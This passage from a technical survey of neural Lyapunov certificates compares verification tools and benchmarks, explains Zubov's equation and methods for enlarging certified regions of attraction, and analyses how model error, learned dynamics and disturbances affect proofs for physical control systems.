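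High dimension in other benchmarks can also be superficial. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 233 test systems from the literature, 29 of which had five or more variables. After they removed duplicates, systems with repeated structure and cases outside the benchmark's scope, only seven of the 29 remained.

The tools in the table also prove different things. FOSSIL and *Hyperlyve* check the whole of a given box, which gives a certified region for the epidemic model but not for the arm. LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues each find a smaller region and certify that. The time limit also matters, since Li and colleagues' own cart-pole proof took 21 hours. Their method could not run on the epidemic model because it does not support a domain with the equilibrium at a corner.

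A fairer test ran three verifiers on the same finished ReLU function with the same conditions. For the epidemic model, *Hyperlyve* took about 3 seconds at every size. α,β-CROWN took 140 seconds with five groups and 22 with six, but timed out with seven or more. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, timed out with four or more groups, but it was faster than *Hyperlyve* on the Lorenz system, taking 8.4 seconds instead of 11.7. On the arm, only *Hyperlyve* finished within the hour. Enumerating the pieces therefore seems to be worthwhile for ReLU functions, at least when the number of pieces is moderate.

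### What has been proved at each dimension

In the next table, "full certificate" means a proof that trajectories from a stated region converge or enter a small set. "Search only" means that a PGD search found no counterexample. Times are for verification alone.

| Variables | System | Time model | Result | Verification time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum | Continuous | Full certificate | 4 s | Li and colleagues |
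| 4 | Cart-pole | Continuous | Full certificate | 21 h | Li and colleagues |
| 4 | Two-link arm | Continuous | Decrease in a box that trajectories can leave | 143 s | *Hyperlyve* |
| 6 | Planar quadrotor | Discrete | Full certificate | 1.1 h | Yang and colleagues |
| 6 | Planar quadrotor | Continuous | Invariance only | 58 h | Li and colleagues |
| 6 | Planar quadrotor | Continuous | Full certificate, subject to a tolerance | About 8 min | *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* |
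| 6 | PVTOL aircraft, ducted fan | Continuous | Search only | None | Li and colleagues |
| 8 | Quadrotor with lidar, output feedback | Discrete | Full certificate | 8.9 h | Yang and colleagues |
| 8 | SCARA robot arm | Continuous | Full certificate, subject to a tolerance | About 9.5 h | *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* |
| 10 | Epidemic model | Continuous | Full certificate | 3 s | *Hyperlyve* |
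| 10 | Five weakly coupled pairs | Continuous | Full certificate, proved in parts | 2 to 23 s | Liu and colleagues |
| 12 | Quadrotor in three dimensions | Continuous | Simulation only | None | Li and colleagues |

V is a neural network in most of these rows, but it is quadratic for both discrete-time quadrotors and the weakly coupled pairs. Shi and colleagues' certified training later shortened verification for both quadrotors.

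The two rows marked "subject to a tolerance" report results from July 2026 that go beyond the earlier continuous-time ones. These results also allow for bounded disturbances, so they prove that trajectories end up near the equilibrium, not that they reach it. The method requires V to fall at a rate of at least ω(x), a positive function chosen in advance, but the verifier may accept a shortfall of up to δ. V is therefore guaranteed to decrease only where ω(x) is larger than δ. The times are for the condition that took longest to check.

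### Proving a large system in parts

If a system consists of small subsystems that influence each other only weakly, an analyst can prove something about each subsystem and then combine the results. The clearest example is the ten-variable system on which Liu and colleagues tested LyZNet. The variables form five pairs, and the equations for one pair are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1x₉²
dx₂/dt = −0.5x₁ − x₂.

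Only the x₉ term comes from another pair. Let V₁ = x₁² + x₂². The x₁x₂ terms cancel, leaving dV₁/dt = −2V₁ − 0.2x₁x₉².

Let r be the distance from zero of the pair that is currently farthest out. If this is the pair above, V₁ = r² and the coupling term is at most 0.2r³, so

dV₁/dt ≤ −2r² + 0.2r³,

which is negative whenever r < 10. The same bound holds for the other four pairs, so the largest distance always shrinks. Every trajectory that starts with all five pairs less than 10 from zero converges to the origin. No step of this proof involves more than two pairs at a time.

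Checking the whole system at once is much harder on a larger domain, even with the same number of variables. With a quadratic V, dReal took 0.19 seconds on [−1, 1]¹⁰ and 4.3 seconds on [−4, 4]¹⁰, but returned no answer after 12 hours on [−10, 10]¹⁰. On that largest domain, LyZNet needed 2 seconds when it treated the system as five pairs and 23 seconds when it treated it as ten single variables. The second approach certified the region [−5, 5]¹⁰. The region from the hand calculation has about 300 times that volume, so the result depends heavily on the choice of parts and functions.

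Liu and colleagues also verified neural functions for this system, but only after restricting the network's structure, and the regions of attraction were worse than those from quadratic functions.

This approach loses precision because it assumes the worst influence from every neighbour at once. It also depends on weak coupling. If the coefficient 0.1 were 1 in every equation, the same argument would cover only distances below 1.

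### Small-gain conditions

A small-gain condition is a general form of weak coupling which requires that an influence passing around any loop of subsystems come back weaker than it started. *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (Grüne, 2020) proves that, for systems meeting such a condition, the number of neurons a network needs to represent a Lyapunov function to a fixed accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

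The saving comes from building V as a sum of functions of only a few variables each. A table with ten values per variable needs 10¹⁰ entries for a general function of ten variables, but only 500 for five functions of two variables each. In *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020), Grüne added a training algorithm and tested it on systems with up to ten variables, including the one above.

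Grüne's theorem concerns the size of the network, not the effort of proving that the trained function works. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody had verified the functions trained for the ten-variable example. A compact V only partly helps a verifier, because dV/dt still combines the variables of all the connected subsystems. The proof takes little computation when the decrease condition also splits into small inequalities, as in the calculation with five pairs.

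### Reusing certificates in networks of similar parts

When a system contains many copies of the same part, one proof may cover them all. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this idea to string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one subsystem to the next. Its algorithm reduces a large network to the smallest one that still needs checking. It can also add new parts to a verified network if a separate check of those parts accounts for their connections to the rest.

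*Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends the method to systems whose parts react after a delay. Subsystems with the same dynamics and the same pattern of connections can share a certificate, so the verifier checks only one of each kind. In a long line of identical vehicles, for example, one in the middle might represent most of the others, but sharing saves no work if every subsystem is different.

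### Short formulas instead of networks

The length of an algebraic proof depends on the formula, as in the epidemic example, because the proof does not divide the domain into boxes. *LLM2Cert* uses such proofs to verify certificates that are not neural networks. A language model proposes a formula for V and, if needed, a controller. The program tests the formula on sampled states and breaks the required conditions into separate statements. An SMT solver or the proof checker Lean must then prove each statement exactly, with no tolerance and no excluded neighbourhood. If a proof fails, the error messages guide the next attempt.

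Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 systems in this way, on tasks that included safety and stability. Of the 49 systems that FOSSIL supports, *LLM2Cert* verified 38 and FOSSIL verified 8. The success rate was 83% on systems from the literature but 60% on the added ones, most of which have five or more variables.

*LLM2Cert* also tested SMT solvers alone on the 81 successful certificates. With a limit of 30 seconds per statement, the solvers verified 58, and raising the limit to 15 minutes added only one. The other 22 were all for non-polynomial systems, and *LLM2Cert* verified them by sending the difficult statements to Lean.

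## Extending the certified region towards the true basin boundary

A successful proof may cover only a small part of the basin. The certified region is usually a sublevel set of V, and its level cannot rise once the set reaches a state where V stops decreasing along trajectories, even if this happens on only one side of the set.

In the running example, dx/dt = −x + x³, let V = x² for x ≥ 0 and V = 4x² for x < 0. This V decreases everywhere in the true basin (−1, 1) except at the origin. Its sublevel sets run from −√c/2 to √c, so the set for c = 1 reaches the equilibrium at 1 but extends only to −0.5 on the left. The certificate misses a quarter of the basin, even though V satisfies the decrease condition there. A training loss that only penalises increases in V inside the basin is zero for this function and also for V = x², so it does not favour the latter, which certifies a larger region.

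### Zubov's equation

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov replaced the inequality with an equation whose solution reaches the same level everywhere on the edge of the basin. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, give his theorem in the following form. An open set D around the origin is exactly the basin of attraction if and only if there are continuous functions W and Ψ on D such that:

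1. W is 0 at the origin and strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in D.
2. Ψ is 0 at the origin and positive elsewhere in D.
3. Outside any small ball around the origin, W and Ψ both stay above some positive number.
4. W tends to 1 at the boundary of D.
5. Along trajectories, ∇W·f = −Ψ(1 − W).

In the running example, W = x² and Ψ = 2x² meet these conditions on (−1, 1):

∇W·f = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) = −Ψ(1 − W).

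W reaches 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, so the basin is exactly (−1, 1). The lopsided function above reaches 1 at −0.5, inside the basin, so it violates the first condition.

The theorem holds because 1 − W changes along trajectories at the rate Ψ(1 − W). Inside D, 1 − W is positive and keeps growing, so a trajectory cannot reach the boundary, where 1 − W is 0. Instead, W decreases and the trajectory converges to the origin. On the boundary, 1 − W stays at 0 as long as Ψ is finite, because its rate of change is proportional to its value. No trajectory can therefore enter D from outside.

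W also has a concrete meaning. Assign each state a running cost ω(x), such as x², and let V(x) be the total cost along the trajectory that starts at x. V falls at exactly the rate ω, because costs already incurred no longer count. Under mild conditions on ω, V is finite inside the basin and infinite outside it. Applying 1 − e^(−αV) or tanh(αV), with α > 0, squeezes V into the range from 0 to 1 and gives a solution of Zubov's equation. Liu and colleagues work this out for the running example with ω = x²:

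V = −½ ln(1 − x²) and W = 1 − e^(−αV) = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2).

Setting α = 2 gives W = x². The integral of W along the trajectory is 0.83 from x = 0.9 and 1.96 from x = 0.99. It grows without limit as the starting point approaches 1, because the state takes longer and longer to move away from the equilibrium at x = 1.

The value of W at a given state depends on the constant α. For example, W = 0.9 at |x| = 0.949 when α = 2, but at |x| = 0.827 when α = 4. A certified level close to 1 therefore does not by itself show that a region covers most of the basin.

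The choice of cost also matters if the basin is unbounded. In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, Liu gives the example dx/dt = −x − x⁵, whose basin is the whole line. With ω = x², the total cost is ½ arctan(x²). This never exceeds π/4, because the state returns from far away very quickly, so W never approaches 1. Liu fixes this by adding a cost away from the origin that grows with the square of the state's speed.

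### Training a network on the equation

A physics-informed neural network learns to satisfy a differential equation. Its loss includes the residual, the difference between the two sides of the equation at sampled states. Zubov's equation suits this approach because it can hold on a domain larger than the basin. W is 1 everywhere outside the basin, so both sides of the equation are zero there. We can therefore train on a box that contains the whole basin without knowing where its edge lies. The decrease condition, in contrast, cannot hold throughout [−2, 2] in the running example, as the first section showed.

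The same property creates a trap, since W = 1 everywhere also solves the equation. The loss needs other terms to exclude that solution. LyZNet, the tool by Liu and colleagues, uses W = tanh(αV) with ω = ‖x‖², for which the equation becomes

∇W·f = −α(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖².

In the running example with α = 1, the solution is W = x²/(2 − x²). The loss adds up three kinds of error:

- the squared residual of the equation at states throughout the domain
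- the error in known values, such as W = 0 at the origin and W = 1 at states outside the basin
- the error relative to values of W from simulated trajectories, where the program adds up the cost until the state is close to the origin or the total passes a limit.

The original 2023 study by Liu and colleagues tested how much the equation and the simulated values each contribute. They trained networks of three sizes on a Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, whose basin is bounded, using either 90,000 simulated values alone, the equation alone, or the equation with 900 simulated values. The table shows the share of the basin that the solver dReal then certified.

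| Network | Simulated values only | Equation only | Equation and 900 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 units | 84.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Two layers of 30 units | 92.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Three layers of 10 units | 95.0% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

The combination did best at every size, though each figure seems to come from a single run. Verification took 31 seconds for the 87.5% region but 6.8 hours for the 96.3% region.

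### From an approximate solution to a proof

A trained network never solves the equation exactly, and small errors matter most near the edge of the basin, where the required rate of decrease, Ψ(1 − W), approaches zero as W approaches 1. If a network's rate of change in the running example stays within 0.05 of the exact value −2x²(1 − x²), it is certain to be negative only for |x| between 0.16 and 0.987. Training does not establish this error bound, because it measures the residual only at sampled states.

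The verifier therefore checks an inequality, using the two-level proof from the section on conditions. W must decrease along trajectories between an inner and an outer level, and a quadratic function proves convergence inside the inner level. W does not have to solve Zubov's equation for this proof to hold. The equation only gives W a shape that lets the outer level reach close to the edge of the basin.

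LyZNet adds a step between the quadratic and neural proofs. It first certifies a small ellipsoid using the linearisation, then looks for a larger sublevel set of the same quadratic from which trajectories must enter the small one. In the running example, the small set extends to 0.577 and the larger one almost to 1, because x² decreases that far. A larger inner region makes the neural proof easier, since the network's output has to decrease along trajectories only outside it.

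The next table compares the results in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* with those of degree-six polynomials found by sum-of-squares programming. The percentages are shares of the true basin. The solver dReal proved the conditions for the neural functions.

| System | Sum of squares | Neural function | Certified level of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, stiffness 1 | 94.17% | 95.64% | 0.898 |
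| Van der Pol, stiffness 3 | 70.88% | 85.12% | 0.640 |
| Two-machine power system | 18.53% | 82.52% | 0.742 |

The neural function barely improves on the polynomial for the first system. The gap is largest for the power system, whose equations contain a sine. The sum-of-squares method had to replace the sine with a Taylor polynomial, and raising the degree of V did not seem to help. The power system's basin also extends beyond the training box, so its percentages presumably refer to the part inside the box.

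None of the certified levels is close to 1, the level at which the exact solution would give the whole basin. Liu and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and to a compromise over network size. Larger networks can represent W more accurately but are difficult to verify with dReal.

All three systems have two state variables. Liu and colleagues also tested a larger, 20-variable system of ten weakly coupled Van der Pol oscillators. They trained a separate network for each oscillator and verified the system in parts. For the two oscillators they plotted, the neural regions were again larger than the sum-of-squares regions.

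*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a similar method for discrete time, starting from a quadratic region and enlarging it with a neural function W. Where W lies between the two levels, the verifier must prove that W falls at the next step, that the next state stays in the domain, and that the current state meets a separate safety constraint.

### What the approximation theorem guarantees

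In an August 2026 paper, Liu shows that neural functions can in principle certify the whole basin for a broad class of systems, including all smooth systems with a stable linearisation. For any closed and bounded part of the basin, some tanh network of Liu's design has a forward-invariant sublevel set that contains that part and lies inside the basin. The sublevel sets of a sequence of such networks can cover the whole basin.

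The design multiplies a known local Lyapunov function V₀ by a positive neural correction:

H(x) = V₀(x)e^(N(x) − N(0)), W(x) = tanh H(x).

H is positive away from the origin for any weights of the network N. It also decreases along trajectories in some neighbourhood of the origin, because the correction factor approaches 1 there and H behaves like V₀.

This design works on a variant of Liu and Fitzsimmons's cubic system from the first section, on which an ordinary tanh network fails near the origin. Liu added higher-order terms to the cubic system and certified a region that includes the origin, using a V₀ that depends on the direction of x and is not real-analytic at the origin. Both dReal and α,β-CROWN confirmed the result.

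The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that a verifier can check it. Each trained candidate still needs its own proof. Liu does not report what share of the basin the certified regions cover, so the examples do not show how closely a trained network approaches the theoretical limit.

### Growing the region and the controller together

LyZNet analyses a fixed closed loop, so the basin is a fixed target. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, by Li, Zhong and colleagues, trains the controller at the same time, which changes the basin as training proceeds. The first stage repeats the following steps:

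1. **Sample both sides of the current edge.** A gradient search moves one batch of states into the set V ≤ c, with c close to 1, and pushes another batch towards V = 1. The first batch shows training where the controller already works, and the second shows it where the region might grow.
2. **Update both networks.** V learns from Zubov's equation and short simulations, while the controller learns to make V fall faster.
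3. **Enlarge the domain at regular intervals.** The program simulates trajectories from inside the current estimate and keeps those that converge. The new box reaches as far in each coordinate as any of these trajectories, plus some extra room.

Step 3 allows for trajectories that would leave a smaller box before they converge, as in the spiral example in the section on conditions.

The short simulations save time by using the network's estimate of the remaining cost. In the running example with W = tanh V, a trajectory from 0.9 reaches 0.605 after one unit of time and accumulates a cost of 0.603. If the network gives the correct value of W at 0.605, the remaining cost is 0.228. The target at 0.9 is then tanh(0.603 + 0.228), or about 0.68, which matches the exact value. An error in the network's value at 0.605 would carry over to the target. Li and colleagues typically simulate for only about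 0.05 seconds.

In one run on the pendulum with the stronger motor, the box grew from ±1 radian and ±2 radians per second to ±30 radians and ±120 radians per second. The second stage then searches for counterexamples between an inner and an outer level of V and trains on them. It also penalises changes to V at the equilibrium and at the edge of the domain, so that these corrections do not undo the shape learned in the first stage.

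The sampling in step 1 was essential. When Li and colleagues used random states instead, no run on the cart-pole or the planar quadrotor passed even a test of simulated trajectories.

### What the reported volumes mean

The table shows the mean region sizes that Li and colleagues report for their method and two earlier ones. The final column gives the type of check behind the figure for their method, which matters as much as the size.

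| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Check of the newest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 18.2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | 70.6 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | Formal proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Not run | 0.93 | 306.1 | Formal proof |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | Not run | 49.9 | 19,100 | PGD search |
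| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.33 | 44.5 | 6.64 million | PGD search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | Not run | Not run | 43,100 | PGD search |

The pendulum region is certified and is about six times as large as the best earlier one. The quadrotor region, with a volume of 6.64 million, is about 149,000 times as large, but it is only a promising candidate. Only a search for counterexamples supports it, and nobody has shown that all of it belongs to the basin. Shi and colleagues' own published quadrotor region, with a volume of 54.4, has a formal proof. The volume of the larger region also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 4.67 million.

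Volume ratios also exaggerate differences in high dimensions. A six-dimensional region with 149,000 times the volume is only about 7.3 times as wide if it grows equally in every direction. By the same calculation, the region is 4.3 times as wide for the cart-pole and 2.5 times as wide for the pendulum.

The comparison is less direct because the earlier methods use fixed boxes, which cap the size of the region. For the pendulum, the region of Shi and colleagues already fills 85% of its box, so most of the newest method's advantage comes from allowing a larger domain. For the quadrotor, the best earlier region in the table fills less than 2% of its box, so the box alone cannot explain the gap.

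Both earlier methods also use discrete time, whereas Li and colleagues assume that the controller responds continuously. A controller that passes their test might fail if it updates its output only at fixed intervals. A fairer comparison would use the same time model and the same large domain for every method, and count only regions with a formal proof.

A larger certified volume can also result from a better controller rather than a better certificate. Li and colleagues' larger regions may come partly from controllers with larger basins, whereas the percentages for LyZNet measure how much of a fixed basin the certificate covers. Reporting the volume with an estimate of the basin's size would distinguish the two effects.

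### Certifying states beyond the training domain

The methods above enlarge the region through training. In November 2026, Ledesma Martin and Pauli showed that a finished network can sometimes certify more than the box it was trained on. Their procedure leaves the weights unchanged:

1. Prove the decrease condition on the original training box.
2. Extend the box by a fixed step on every side and check only the new ring of states.
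3. Repeat until a ring fails or the box reaches a preset limit.
4. Find the smallest value of V among the states outside the last verified box that a single step could reach. The certified region is a sublevel set just below that value.

In the running example, suppose an analyst has proved that V = x² decreases along trajectories in [−0.5, 0.5], except at the origin. If the region is expanded in steps of 0.2, the rings out to 0.7 and 0.9 pass the check. The next ring, out to 1.1, fails because V increases along trajectories where |x| > 1. The procedure therefore certifies [−0.9, 0.9], and smaller steps would bring this region closer to the true basin boundary.

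Ledesma Martin and Pauli applied the procedure to the six forms of V described in the training section. The table shows the mean certified area before and after expansion, with failed runs counted as zero.

| Form of V | Pendulum before | Pendulum after | Path tracking before | Path tracking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) − g(0) | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| max(0, g(x) − g(0)) plus a norm | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
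| Input-convex plus a norm | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Input-convex plus a squared norm | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

On the pendulum, the certified area grew at least fourfold for every form. The mean and standard deviation reported for PLNet imply that four of its five runs reached the preset limit, a box from −30 to 30. The proof never failed in those runs, so the area could probably have grown further.

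The gains were smaller and less regular on path tracking. In a separate test of PLNet's settings, one network failed at the first new ring and gained nothing. The quadratic started with a smaller region than PLNet, but its final region was more than twice as large as PLNet's. The best function inside the training box is therefore not always the best outside it, which is a reason to run the expansion on several candidates before choosing one.

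The procedure takes only about two minutes for the pendulum. But it extends the box by the same amount on all sides, so a single bad state in a ring stops the expansion in every direction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest adaptive or uneven steps. The expanded certificate still excludes the neighbourhood around the equilibrium.

A verifier does not use the training samples, so a proof outside the training box is as strong as one inside it. That proof is still needed, because a candidate can satisfy the decrease condition inside the box and violate it just outside. Both V = x² and the candidate V = x² − 0.615x⁴ from the section on training satisfy the condition on [−0.9, 0.9] except at the origin. But the second increases along trajectories just beyond |x| = 0.902, so it would fail in the next ring, while V = x² would pass almost up to |x| = 1.

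The same rule applies when the extra evidence comes from sampling. Liu trained a network for the ten-variable system of weakly coupled pairs on the box [−40, 40]¹⁰ and tested it at about a million random states. About half of the states lay in the proposed region, and W decreased at every one of those. Liu describes this as numerical evidence, not a formal certificate.

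## Whether the certificate holds for the physical system

A verifier proves that V decreases along the solutions of a set of equations. A physical machine doesn't follow those equations exactly, because it is subject to friction, wind and wear, and its control computer takes time to respond. The proof carries over to the machine if V decreases fast enough in the model to outweigh the effect of the largest possible difference between the model and the machine.

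### How much model error a certificate can absorb

Let f be the closed-loop dynamics in the model and f + d those of the machine. Suppose the error d is never larger than ε anywhere in the verified domain. Along the machine's trajectories, V changes at the rate

∇V·(f + d) = ∇V·f + ∇V·d ≤ ∇V·f + |∇V|ε.

If |∇V| is at most G throughout the domain, the last term is at most Gε. V therefore decreases on the physical system wherever it decreases faster than Gε in the model. This holds even if the error changes over time, so it covers gusts of wind as well as wrong constants in the model.

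In the running example, V = x² and |∇V| = 2|x|, so the time derivative of V is at most −2x²(1 − x²) + 2|x|ε. This bound is negative where |x|(1 − x²) > ε.

| Largest error ε | V certain to decrease from \|x\| = | up to \|x\| = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.946 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.879 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 | 0.786 |
| Above 0.385 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

The last row follows because |x|(1 − x²) is at most 2/(3√3), about 0.385, for x between −1 and 1. No other choice of V would improve these limits. A constant push of 0.1 creates equilibria at 0.101 and 0.946, and the state diverges from any start above 0.946. A constant push of 0.4 makes the state diverge even from 0.

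Using one value of G for the whole domain is simpler but wastes some of the margin. With G = 2, the largest slope on [−1, 1], an error of ε = 0.1 leaves only the states with |x| between 0.336 and 0.942, and no states remain once ε reaches 0.25. It is better for the verifier to use |∇V(x)|ε at each state.

The conclusion also becomes weaker. With ε = 0.1, a trajectory that starts within 0.946 of the origin ends up within about 0.101 of it, but may never converge to it. If the error is nonzero at the origin, the machine does not rest there. In higher dimensions, trajectories end up in the smallest sublevel set that contains all the states where the margin fails, provided this set lies inside the certified region.

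The state still converges exactly if the error shrinks along with it. Suppose |d| ≤ k|x|. Then dV/dt ≤ −2x²(1 − k − x²), and every trajectory starting from |x| < √(1 − k) converges to 0. For k = 0.1 this limit is 0.949. A slightly wrong feedback gain causes an error of this kind, but a wrong mass in a quadrotor model does not, because it changes the thrust needed to hover and so moves the resting point.

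### Learning the dynamics from samples

If a system's equations are unknown, a neural network can learn them from data. The proof then needs a bound on the network's error at unmeasured states. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) derive such a bound from limits on how fast the true and learned dynamics can change with the state.

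Take any pair of state and input whose nearest sample is at most δ away. Over that distance, the true dynamics change by at most K_f δ and the network by at most K_φ δ. At the sample itself they differ by at most α. The error anywhere is therefore at most

K_f δ + α + K_φ δ.

For the certificate to hold for the physical system, dReal has to prove that V decreases in the learned model at a rate above some β, where β is larger than M times the model's error and M is an upper bound on |∇V|. A second network represents V, and its training loss penalizes |∇V| to keep the required β small. Simply scaling V down would not help, because its rate of decrease would shrink by the same factor.

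The table works through the numbers that Zhou and colleagues report for two of their three systems.

| Quantity | Path following | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f, limit for the true dynamics | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_φ, limit for the network | 108 | 633.8 |
| δ, distance to the nearest sample | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| α, largest error at a sample | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Resulting bound on the model error | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
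| M, limit on the slope of V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Margin needed | 0.0988 | 0.0196 |
| Margin β used | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Both margins are just large enough. For the pendulum, 83% of the error bound comes from K_φ, the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep the network can be. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the dynamics with almost the same Lipschitz constant as the dynamics themselves, but the trained network's constant was 19 times as high. Training a smoother network would therefore reduce the bound more than lowering the network's error at the samples.

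The values of δ are harder to accept. For path following, the samples have to cover a disc of radius 0.8 and inputs from −5 to 5. Placing a sample within 0.0001 of every point in that space takes at least 4.8 trillion samples, and the same calculation for the pendulum gives almost 4 quadrillion. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many samples they used for these two systems. They report 9 million for a third system, which has no input. If δ was larger than reported, the margins are too small.

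The method also requires the user to know K_f and the linearisation at the equilibrium in advance, which would not be available for an unknown machine. For path following, Zhou and colleagues computed K_f from the equations that the method treats as unknown. Their data came from simulation and had no noise. They did check the finished functions against the true equations, and report that all three were valid Lyapunov functions.

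V cannot decrease at a fixed rate β all the way to the equilibrium, so the solver skips a ball around it. Zhou and colleagues assume that a quadratic function from the known linearisation covers that ball. For the pendulum, the ball reaches at least 0.4 radians, or 23°, so this assumption must be proved separately for the trained controller.

The path-following controller also seems to miss its equilibrium slightly. Its published formula is u = 5 tanh(−5.95539d − 4.03426θ + 0.19740), where d is the distance error and θ the angle error. The paper gives no speed, but at a speed of 1 on a circle of radius 1, the vehicle needs u = 1 on the path, which requires a constant of tanh⁻¹(0.2) = 0.20273. The published constant equals arctan(0.2), which suggests that someone used arctan instead of tanh⁻¹. With that constant, the vehicle would settle only about 0.0009 from the path rather than converge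 to it exactly.

Ladner and colleagues describe a quadrotor benchmark that has the same issue. Extending a proof from the benchmark's fitted network to the aircraft would require constants like those in the table.

### Where there are no data

Far from any measurement, many different dynamics are consistent with the data. *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (Tacchi, Lian and Jones, 2024) requires V to decrease under all of them, without fitting a model. The method needs a fixed set of measurements and a known limit K on how fast the dynamics can change with the state x. If the measured rate at xᵢ is fᵢ, the true rate at x must lie within K‖x − xᵢ‖ of fᵢ.

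Suppose we know only that K = 2 on [−1, 1] for the dynamics in the running example, and we measure a rate of −0.375 at x = 0.5. The rate at a nearby state must then be negative as long as 2|x − 0.5| is below 0.375, so V = x² is certain to decrease between 0.3125 and 0.6875. Outside that interval, a rate of zero is also consistent with the measurement and K, so the system might have an equilibrium there, where no V could decrease.

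Three more measurements, at 0.22, 0.75 and 0.9, extend the proof to all states between about 0.116 and 0.985. Covering states closer to 0 takes more and more measurements, because the width of the interval each one covers is roughly proportional to the measured state's distance from 0. Knowing that 0 is an equilibrium does not help, because it does not rule out a rate of zero at nearby states. Bounded measurement noise shrinks every interval. With errors of up to 0.1, the measurement at 0.5 covers only the states from 0.3625 to 0.6375.

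For this reason Tacchi and colleagues start from a small set around the equilibrium already known to lie in the region of attraction, and use the data to enlarge it. They divide the domain into cells with flat sides and make V linear on each, instead of using a neural network. Within a cell, they split the gradient of V into one part per measurement and bound the worst case for each part separately. This is more cautious than considering all the measurements together, but it turns the search for V into a convex optimisation problem.

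### Known terms with unknown coefficients

An engineer who knows which terms appear in the equations needs much less data. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) assumes that dx/dt = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and only the coefficient matrix A is unknown. If the measurements have no noise and are varied enough, solving a linear equation recovers A exactly, so a model found from a few states is correct everywhere.

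The state variables in their magnetic-levitation example are the magnetic flux in a coil, the air gap below it and the momentum of an iron ball. The controller must hold the ball at a gap of 7 mm. The domain covers gaps within 1.5 mm of this and ball speeds up to about 0.095 metres per second. Holding the ball takes about 2.8 volts, and the controller may add or subtract up to 2 volts. Hu and colleagues identified the model from 50 simulated samples, although six suitable ones would have been enough for a list of six functions.

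They rescaled the domain to [−1, 1]³, trained V and the controller together, and then used dReal to prove that V is positive and decreasing throughout this cube except in a ball of radius 0.04 around the equilibrium. This proof is complete for the identified model. Inside the ball, they used a quadratic Lyapunov function. They calculated that this local argument works for any excluded radius below 0.0617, but they used the largest curvature of the dynamics found at densely sampled states, so the argument still needs a guaranteed bound on the curvature.

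The example ran in simulation, and the list of functions contained exactly the terms in the simulated equations. On a real magnet, a missing term for magnetic saturation or air resistance would cause an error that this method does not bound.

Measurement noise can make the fitted model wrong even when the list of terms is complete. Suppose an analyst knows that the running example has the form dx/dt = ax + bx³ and measures the rate at x = 0.1 and x = 0.3. Exact values give a = −1 and b = 1. With errors of −0.01 and +0.01, the result is a = −1.12 and b = 2.67, and the predicted basin shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.65. Reversing the two errors gives a = −0.88 and b = −0.67, a model in which every state converges. A proof for that model could certify x = 2, a state from which the real system diverges.

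Hu and colleagues require the Lyapunov function V to decrease for every matrix A consistent with the data and a stated noise limit. They tested this on a pendulum with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate. The solver dReal proved the stronger condition outside a ball of radius 0.05 in rescaled coordinates. Adding samples made the condition harder to satisfy because the limit on total noise grows with the number of samples, but Hu and colleagues could still certify the system with 1,000. The proof accounts for noise only in the data used to identify the model and assumes that the controller receives the exact state when it runs.

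### Training against disturbances

A certificate trained on an exact model may have little margin to spare. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, by Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), builds the margin into training. The disturbance enters as Gd, where the matrix G now specifies which state variables it affects, and its size is at most ε(x), which may depend on the state. Outside a ball of radius μ, V must satisfy

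∇V·f + ‖∇V G‖ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where ω(x) is a positive rate chosen in advance. The second term is the most that any allowed disturbance can add to dV/dt. The weights of both networks are constrained so that V and the controller can never change faster than a set limit. This gives the verifier a bound on ∇V for free.

Training starts from LQR. Besides the usual penalties for violations, the loss has a term that pushes V towards a constant value on the boundary of the domain, so that a sublevel set can fill more of the domain. For the smallest V network tested, the table lists the disturbance each certificate allows for and the share of the domain it covers.

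| System | Disturbance allowed | Relative size | Radius μ | Share of domain | LQR share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.1 N m of torque, plus friction | Up to 2.7% of motor limit | 0.3 | 71.9% | 23.3% |
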